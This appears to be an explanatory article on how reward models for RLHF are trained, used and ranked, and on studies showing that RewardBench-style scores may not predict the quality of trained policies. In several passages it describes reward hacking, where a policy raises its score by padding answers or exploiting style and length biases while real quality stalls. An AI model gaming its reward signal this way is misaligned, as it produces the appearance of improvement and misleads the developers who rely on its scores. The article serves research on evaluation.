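# Matching reward models to a company's own values and training recipe, and why benchmark rankings may not predict results

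## How reward models are trained, used and ranked

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores late in training, once a language model can already write fluent text, to make it more helpful, accurate or careful. The language model being trained with the scores is called the policy. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy to earn high scores from a reward model.

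A program can check some answers without a reward model, by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key or running code against tests. Most requests to an assistant cannot be checked this way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that training for general requests still depends on a reward model that has learned from examples how to score answers. Public benchmarks have ranked reward models since 2024, and a developer who needs one is tempted to download the top-ranked one.

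### From preference pairs to scores

Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. *RewardBench* (2024), in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the first public benchmark of reward models, describes the usual way to collect these pairs. People read a prompt and several answers and pick the answer they prefer, and each choice is recorded as the prompt, the chosen answer and a rejected one. Now a language model often makes the choice instead. One data set used for training in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. Human judges also often disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators in a widely used data set from Anthropic.

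To build the reward model, a developer usually starts from an existing language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the pairs is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

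$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference $d$ into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that judges will pick the first answer about 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Under this formula, only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful, and a score of 2.0 from one reward model is not comparable with a 2.0 from another.

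Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the first answer was the chosen one and 1.70 if it was the rejected one. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size $1-\sigma(d)$, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Training therefore changes the weights most for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

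### Best-of-N and policy-gradient training

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes $N$ answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy has to generate $N$ answers for each request instead of one, and the method can only return answers the policy could already produce. It also uses only the order of the scores, so an answer that wins by 0.01 is treated the same as one that wins by 5.

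Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are the common algorithms, and they share a loop:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm compares each score with what it would have expected for that prompt, for instance the average of the other answers in the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers above that level become more likely and answers below it less likely.
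5. The changed policy writes the next batch.

Here the size of the scores matters as well as their order. The answers also change during training, so the reward model is soon scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

In its barest form, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, write out, the aim is to maximise the expected score over the prompts and the policy's own answers. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with:

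$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

$D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main training runs. With that value, an answer that is 20 times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model loses $0.05 \times \log 20$, about 0.15, from its score. The effect of that deduction depends on how widely the reward model's scores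 are spread. If one model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much, unless the developer rescales the scores first.

The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates quality. Both uses search for answers with high scores, which include good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. When the overrated answers predominate, the result is reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. For example, if a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers.

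Wang and colleagues found a mild form of this in best-of-N sampling, on five sets of tasks with checkable answers. As the number of candidates per prompt grew to 32, accuracy under some of the reward models they compared levelled off or dropped, because a larger pool gave those models more chances to rank a wrong answer first. Accuracy under their own design kept rising, so the effect depends on the reward model. In training, the KL penalty limits how far a policy can go wrong, but it penalizes good and bad changes at the same rate.

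### How RewardBench 2 turns scores into a ranking

The direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy against each one, but that takes a lot of compute. A benchmark instead tests them on a fixed set of prompts for which its builders already know the right answers. RewardBench 2, the successor to Ai2's 2024 benchmark, has 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets a right answer apart | How the builders checked |
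|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Small programs tested the constraint, and people reviewed the items |
| Math | 183 | Its result is correct | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires | GPT-4o applied the rubrics, then people checked |
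| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question that the user asked | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers | People wrote and checked the items with help from AI models |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores each answer separately, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores highest. Random scoring would give an accuracy of 25%.

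Ties needs a different rule because its prompts have many right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. Malik and colleagues combine two tests: whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose the right answers range from 2.4 for violet to 3.0 for red, and the best wrong answer scores 1.0. The gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.6, so the reward model passes both tests. If red scored 5.0 instead, the order would still be correct, but the spread would be 2.6, wider than the gap. A policy trained on such scores would get more reward for switching from violet to red than for switching from the best wrong answer to violet.

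The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain has, so one prompt in precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the AI company Skywork, scores 84.6, 66.3, 77.6, 96.7, 98.4 and 81.2 in the order of the table, for a final score of 84.1.

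The choice of weighting affects the ranking. In the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as judge, averages 79.5 and ranks just above another Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 78.4. Counting every prompt equally would put the Skywork model ahead, at about 84.4 to Gemini's 80.4. Neither weighting is wrong, and a developer whose users mostly ask for one kind of help might choose a third.

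### Why scores fell by 20 points

The first RewardBench tested reward models on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. A model got a pair right if it scored the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gave 50%. The pairs fell into four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the benchmark also included some older preference data sets. Many pairs had what the accompanying paper, *RewardBench*, calls subtle but verifiable reasons for preferring one answer, such as a bug or an incorrect fact in the other.

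Within two years, the best models scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the progress is hard to interpret because some training data contained test material. Skywork removed 4,957 preference pairs from one of its training sets after they turned out to overlap with RewardBench prompts.

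On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists its score on the original as 93.1.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a reward model now has to score the right answer above three wrong ones at once. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the same RewardBench 2 items with answers compared in pairs and in groups of four, leaving out Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B reached 95.0% when the right answer was compared with each wrong one separately and 87.6% when it had to beat all three. If the three comparisons were independent, the score would have fallen to 85.7%. The actual score is a little higher, presumably because a reward model's errors cluster on the same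 difficult prompts. Weaker models should lose more, since their errors compound faster.

The other part comes from the test material. The first benchmark used prompts from existing evaluations, which developers knew and might have trained on. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot, and the builders checked the collection for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Factuality, precise instruction following and Ties are new domains. Precise instruction following is the hardest of the six domains for most models. In the table of top results that Malik and colleagues published, 14 of the 21 models score below 50 on it.

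They also noticed that scores on the two versions correlate more strongly for reward models they had trained themselves than for models from elsewhere. They think this may be because outside developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. This evidence is weak because the outside models also vary more in design, but it is consistent with the overlap that Skywork found.

### The leaderboard and its readers

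When Malik and colleagues published their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small specialised model, led with 84.1. It ranked above much larger general models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5). The Skywork series has held up well in its class. In October 2026, Nandakishore chose Skywork-Reward-V2-8B as the best open reward model of its type with at most 8 billion parameters, based on a snapshot of the leaderboard.

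General models have since caught up with it. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 81.1 with an ordinary judging prompt. It scored 85.0 when it followed a written procedure for choosing rubrics, checklists and checking tools to suit each question, and 86.0 when it also received reference material for individual questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which has item-by-item results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

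Nathan Lambert, one of the leaderboard's builders, advises users in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* to look at the dimensions that matter to them rather than "a narrow one-size-fits-all score". Ai2 had already said in 2024 that someone still needed to find out how benchmark scores relate to the performance of the policies that come out of training. The leaderboard gives each reward model a single rank, but developers start from different policies, train them on different prompts and want different behaviour from them, so the rank may not tell a developer much about the policy they will end up with.

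## How well benchmark scores have predicted trained models

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between a reward model's rank and the performance of the policy it produces. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings behave and then uses the predictions to act. The most accurate predictor there does not always give the best behaviour, because accuracy is measured over all predictions and the task may depend on only a few of them.

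RLHF has three parts that developers tune more or less separately, each with its own metric. The reward model is judged by how often it agrees with held-out human choices, the policy by its score from the reward model, and the finished assistant by whatever tests its developers care about. Reward models at the time agreed with human choices in 60 to 75% of cases at best. Lambert and Calandra argued that people assume these metrics improve together, but that nobody had shown it. They cite Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because it treated a routine computing term as violent. Their position paper included no experiment, so it did not establish how large the mismatch between the metrics is.

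### Simulated ground truth

Measuring the mismatch requires knowing how good a policy's answers really are, and nobody can write human preference down as a formula. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a second reward model to stand in for human preference. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, swapping the labels on a different fraction of the pairs for each model. Each model then served as the ground-truth reward, with each of the other nine as a flawed copy of it, giving 90 combinations.

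They optimised a policy against each reward model, once with best-of-N and once with PPO without a KL penalty, and computed how much of the possible improvement a flawed copy delivered:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

$J$ is the average ground-truth reward of a policy's answers. Suppose the starting policy earns 1.0, a policy trained on the ground truth earns 3.0, and one trained on the copy earns 2.2. The copy's share of the possible gain is then (2.2 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.6.

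The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench items and this share was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems a little harsh. They also recorded how the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked against the others, which is more relevant to a developer choosing from a leaderboard. Under PPO the average reciprocal rank was 0.52, so that policy typically ranked around second out of nine. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could still differ a great deal.

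A simple model of error shows why that is surprising. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, $r = r^{*} + z$, and both are normally distributed. When someone selects answers for a high $r$, only a fraction $d$ of the gain in score is real, and that fraction depends on accuracy $a$ alone:

$$d = \frac{\sigma_{r^*}^2}{\sigma_{r^*}^2 + \sigma_z^2} = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

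Half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%. The formula assumes a pattern of errors for which accuracy alone predicts the real share of the gain. Wen and colleagues found outliers that the formula does not allow. At similar levels of accuracy, true reward hardly fell during optimisation when one reward model was the ground truth, but fell for nearly every copy when another was. Systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, would have this effect because a policy can learn to exploit them. Accuracy also treats harmful and harmless errors alike, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests a harm-aware version of it.

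The choice of test items mattered too. For PPO, the most predictive pairs combined an answer near the top of the quality range with one from the middle, while for best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. This makes sense, since PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, where the reward model has to tell good from very good. Testing on on-policy answers, taken from the policy's own starting model, was only slightly more predictive than using the original RewardBench answers under PPO (0.65 against 0.61), and it was less predictive under best-of-N (0.64 against 0.75).

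This evidence comes from ten reward models that share a base model and training data and differ only in random label noise, so the 90 combinations overlap heavily. Reward models on a leaderboard also differ in base model, data and biases, so I expect accuracy to predict less there.

### Human votes on nine policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained models. They picked nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping everything else the same. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, making the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The reward model was used only to make the pairs. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The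 highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and they drew a rank at random to select the rejected one.

The nine policies then went onto Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the policy |
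|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The largest gain that any of the nine made over the original was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the bottom four are indistinguishable from one another and from no training. The largest of the nine reward models came last. One of the bottom four, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had scored 93.1 on the original RewardBench.

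Frick and colleagues compared these results with 12 metrics in 12 domains. The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes, which correlated with the policies' ranking at 0.77. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they scored each reward model close to its result on its weakest category of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Metrics of how well a reward model ranked 20 whole chatbots, rather than single answers, had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results among these top models.

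The 0.77 correlation needs some care because the test votes, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final votes all come from Chatbot Arena. The best predictor was therefore agreement with the same crowd that later judged the policies, which makes the result more useful to developers whose users resemble that crowd. The correlation fell slightly when Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style. Some of the same researchers also built the two Athene reward models at the top of the ranking.

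Their other test set measures whether reward models can pick out correct answers to maths, coding and knowledge questions. Across all nine reward models, average accuracy on it correlates with the Arena scores at about 0.60, but removing one model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to about 0.33.

### Style, length and reward model size

Style is a likely reason why a reward model with a high RewardBench score can still lead to a poor policy. Early test sets often paired a better answer from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising how strong models write. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers to about four in five of its prompts, with an error or a needless refusal in the worse one. The remaining prompts are harmful requests, for which an uncensored model wrote the worse answer. Each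 answer appears in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and bullet points.

In the paper's opening example, a reward model scored statements about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

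The benchmark's hard items pair a correct answer in a plainer style with a wrong one in a fancier style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score of nearly 40 reward models, 70.1%, but it scored 46.6% on the hard items, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the easy items, where style favours the correct answer, it scored 89.0%.

To test whether this carries over to policies, Liu and colleagues used four reward models from Ai2's Tülu 2.5 series and the policies trained with them using PPO. Higher reward model accuracy on hard chat items went with a smaller drop in the policy's score when an evaluation corrected for length and formatting. The link is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the trend depends mostly on one reward model, which had 52.8% accuracy. The other three had 20.2, 15.9 and 12.6%.

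RM-Bench reports a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and policy results across maths, code and safety tasks, against 0.21 for RewardBench. The published significance levels fit 12 data points, which would be the four reward models counted once for each of the three kinds of task. The comparison uses hard accuracy for maths and safety, but normal accuracy, where both answers share a style, for code. The paper gives a reason for that choice, but each such choice makes a good correlation easier to get.

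Across the five reward models that are both on RM-Bench and among Frick and colleagues' nine, the RM-Bench average correlates with the policy's Arena score at about −0.6. Five models are far too few to conclude that RM-Bench is misleading, but the result makes the 0.55 correlation look less like a general property of the benchmark. In an experiment with 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues likewise found that their doubts about RewardBench 2 extend to other accuracy benchmarks, including RM-Bench.

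The cleanest comparison of reward model sizes is in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same kind of data, about 82,000 preference pairs. The models scored 91.98, 93.22, 93.56 and 95.15 on RewardBench, respectively. The team then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The main outcome was the policy's score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. This was measured with and without a correction for style.

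With the style correction on, the 72B reward model gave the best policy. The 7B model looked much better without the correction than with it because, as the training curves showed, its policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed far more stable under the 72B model. The policy trained with the 72B model also scored about three points higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while coding results differed by less than one point.

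Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that RewardBench is useful but does not always predict the outcome. They suspect that gains above a score of about 90 no longer matter much, and that reward models above that level differ in how easily a policy can game them. Their experiment does not settle whether this is right. In this experiment, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also gave the best style-corrected result.

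### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

More recent studies look at generative reward models, which are language models that write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Researchers can check the written reasoning as well as the choice.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. They scored 88.5 and 87.9 respectively on RewardBench 2, with its items split into pairs, and differed by at most 0.6 points on two other test sets. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy earned a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise. Reward climbed steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

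The judges differed in how often their reasons were sound. Lai and colleagues use the term spurious correctness for a correct verdict reached for an unsound reason. In one of their illustrations, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but because it uses bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge will presumably learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a set of preferences with written human comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

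They therefore proposed a stricter score, the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. On a sample of 53 items, its checks agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then correlated both scores with the trained policies' average result on eight tests. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38 for ordinary accuracy and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the stricter score.

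These correlations appear to rest on seven judges, the six in the published table of policies and RRM-32B. The correlations are easy to recompute for the six.

| Test set | Accuracy, all judges | Stricter score, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

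Ordinary accuracy predicted poorly largely because of one judge, RRM-32B. That judge still belongs in the comparison, because developers want to predict a collapse in training, and the stricter score did rank it last. But the data can't show precisely how much better the stricter score is. Two of the six other judges had also been trained to raise the stricter score, so the predictor isn't independent of the method being tested. I would treat the stricter score as a promising check that needs to be tried on judges from other developers.

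*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of trained creative-writing judges: those that reasoned before giving a verdict and those that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed story pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when both kinds were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

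That comparison measured results with a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. Like the judges that did better, it gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained in a similar way, which may have favored them. A smaller follow-up that used a different measure was inconclusive. The two groups of judges also differed in training method, so the result does not show that reasoning itself does harm.

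A judge can also score well on a benchmark but give rewards that are of little use for training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. GRPO learns from the differences between those rewards, so it had little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and trained the best policy. The paper measured reward spread on only eight groups of four answers per judge.

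### How much the correlations can bear

Each of these studies trained policies with only a handful of reward models. The table gives a rough 95% range for each correlation, calculated with the standard method, which assumes the data points are independent.

| Source | Predictor | Correlation | Basis | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human votes | 0.77 | 9 reward models | 0.22 to 0.95 |
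| Liu and colleagues | RM-Bench | 0.55 | 4 reward models, 12 points | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| Liu and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.21 | 4 reward models, 12 points | −0.41 to 0.70 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 7 judges | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | Verdict and reasons on HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 7 judges | 0.68 to 0.99 |

The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest. Liu and colleagues' 12 points are not independent, and Frick and colleagues' 0.77 comes from the best of many metrics they tried, which tends to inflate it. Most of the ranges overlap, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the benchmarks.

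Correlations also shrink when the reward models in a study are all about equally good. If a benchmark correlates with results at $r$ over a wide field, and someone then studies a narrower field whose scores have only a fraction $u$ of the original spread, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

provided the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.80 over the whole field falls to 0.32 when the spread shrinks to a quarter. The benchmark is as informative as before, but the differences left to detect are small compared with everything else that affects a training run.

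A narrow range of scores pulls a correlation towards zero, which accounts for some of the disagreement between the studies. Wen and colleagues deliberately damaged their reward models to different degrees and got fairly high correlations. Frick and colleagues chose reward models from the top of RewardBench, Nvidia's four reward models lay within 3.2 points of each other, and the accuracies of Lai and colleagues' judges on HelpSteer3 all fell between 72 and 77%. A narrow range cannot by itself make a correlation negative, but with nine reward models, a negative figure could easily be due to chance.

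Benchmarks are precise enough to remove bad candidates, and they take very little compute compared with training a policy. Wang, Lee and colleagues say that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poorly aligned policies. The benchmark also let them rule out one candidate without training a policy. A reward model built on Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode scored 46.4, below chance, while the same base model with reasoning off scored 91.7.

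*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result in robotics. It compares 15 pairings of a reward with a robot task. Offline tests identified the one clearly broken reward but did not reliably rank the good ones.

Benchmarks don't catch every bad reward model, however. RRM-32B passed every standard test and still ruined the policy trained with it. Benchmarks are much better at exposing a reward model that misjudges the kinds of answers in the test set than one that fails only when training pushes a policy toward its weak points.

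### Training method and choice of outcome

How well benchmark scores predict results depends partly on how strongly training optimizes against the reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy predicted results better under best-of-N, which picks from answers the policy already gives, than under PPO. The gap was largest in mathematics, where a reward model's accuracy on maths items correlated with maths results at 0.61 under best-of-N and only 0.15 under PPO. The DPO runs that Frick and colleagues used also optimize mildly. The reward model scored answers from the original Llama model once, before training, so the policy had no chance to find new answers that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that online methods such as PPO may require different things of a reward model. Even a benchmark built for one purpose can predict PPO results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench*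 (2026), which tests for individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 with them.

Details of the training recipe can matter as much as the reward model. With Nvidia's 7B reward model, a basic set-up gave an ArenaHard score of 46.6 at step 350, the best point before training collapsed. Averaging the loss differently and capping extreme rewards kept training stable until step 950 and raised the score to 50.8. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, the same changes made no useful difference. If a developer compares a weak and a strong reward model under a single recipe, part of the measured gap may arise because the recipe suits one of them better.

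How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on which test measures success. Lai and colleagues published separate results for each of their eight tests. Across the six judges in their table, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlates at about 0.90 with the policies' scores on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, but at about 0.05 with the same policies' scores on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition. The developers of a chat assistant and a maths tutor could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the benchmark from the same table.

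Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on when training stops. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to 83% accuracy and compared it with the untrained original, which had 60% accuracy. The policy trained with the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the other policy ever reached. By step 460, it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

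## An experiment with 17 reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both uses of a reward model, best-of-N sampling and PPO. They used the same policy throughout, Tulu 3 8B SFT, from Ai2's open Tulu series. It had been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but had not yet had any preference training, so a reward model could still improve it a lot. Benchmark scores predicted the best-of-N results well, but under PPO the reward models with the highest scores produced some of the worst policies.

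### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt, and Malik and colleagues graded the picks as if they were the policy's only answers. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated with the average result at 0.87. With so many reward models, the rough 95% range is narrow, from 0.82 to 0.91. That range assumes the reward models are independent, which they may not be, because the team had trained 120 reward models of its own from a few base models and two data sets.

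Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best. Maths scores strongly predicted results on the maths tests and also on coding. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the choice of tests, since none of the seven directly measures those skills.

The choice of policy also helped. The team tried generating the answers with three stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but more of their 16 answers were already right, so a good reward model had less room to improve the results. Results on the seven tests also stopped correlating even with one another. Using the weaker model is a sensible way to tell reward models apart, but it means that the 0.87 applies to a policy whose answers vary a lot in quality. A developer with a strong policy should expect a weaker link on any test that the policy mostly passes.

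### The PPO runs

For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models. Most started from a Tulu 3 8B model, and three started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each was trained on one or both of two sets of preference pairs. The Tulu set has about 270,000 pairs and includes answers written by the policy itself. Skywork's set has about 80,000 pairs from existing collections. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu set.

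The outcome measure was the policy's average score on nine tests from Ai2's Tulu 3 suite. The policy scored 54.1 before training. Ai2 had trained another model, Tulu 3 8B DPO, from the same starting point on the Tulu pairs without a reward model, and it scores 60.3.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
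| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
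| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable.

Malik and colleagues made three of the reward models bad on purpose by flipping labels so that the worse answer counted as the better one. All three scored poorly on the benchmark. Training with a reward model that scored 21.9, about what random scoring would give, made the policy neither better nor worse. The one that scored 6.1 usually ranked a wrong answer first, and the policy trained with it lost 16 points.

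The nine good reward models in the first row differed by as much as 19 points on the benchmark, but this had no visible effect on the policy. All nine policies ended within about a point of the DPO version. The highest result, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

Two pairs of runs in the full table suggest how much of this is noise. Two reward models with the same listed base, data and settings led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, and another such pair, both from Llama, led to scores of 54.5 and 55.8. The 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine is therefore about what repeating a run might produce. The reporting may also have hidden differences, because Malik and colleagues gave the score of the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs over several settings. A policy that peaked early and then collapsed would look as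 good as one that stayed at its peak.

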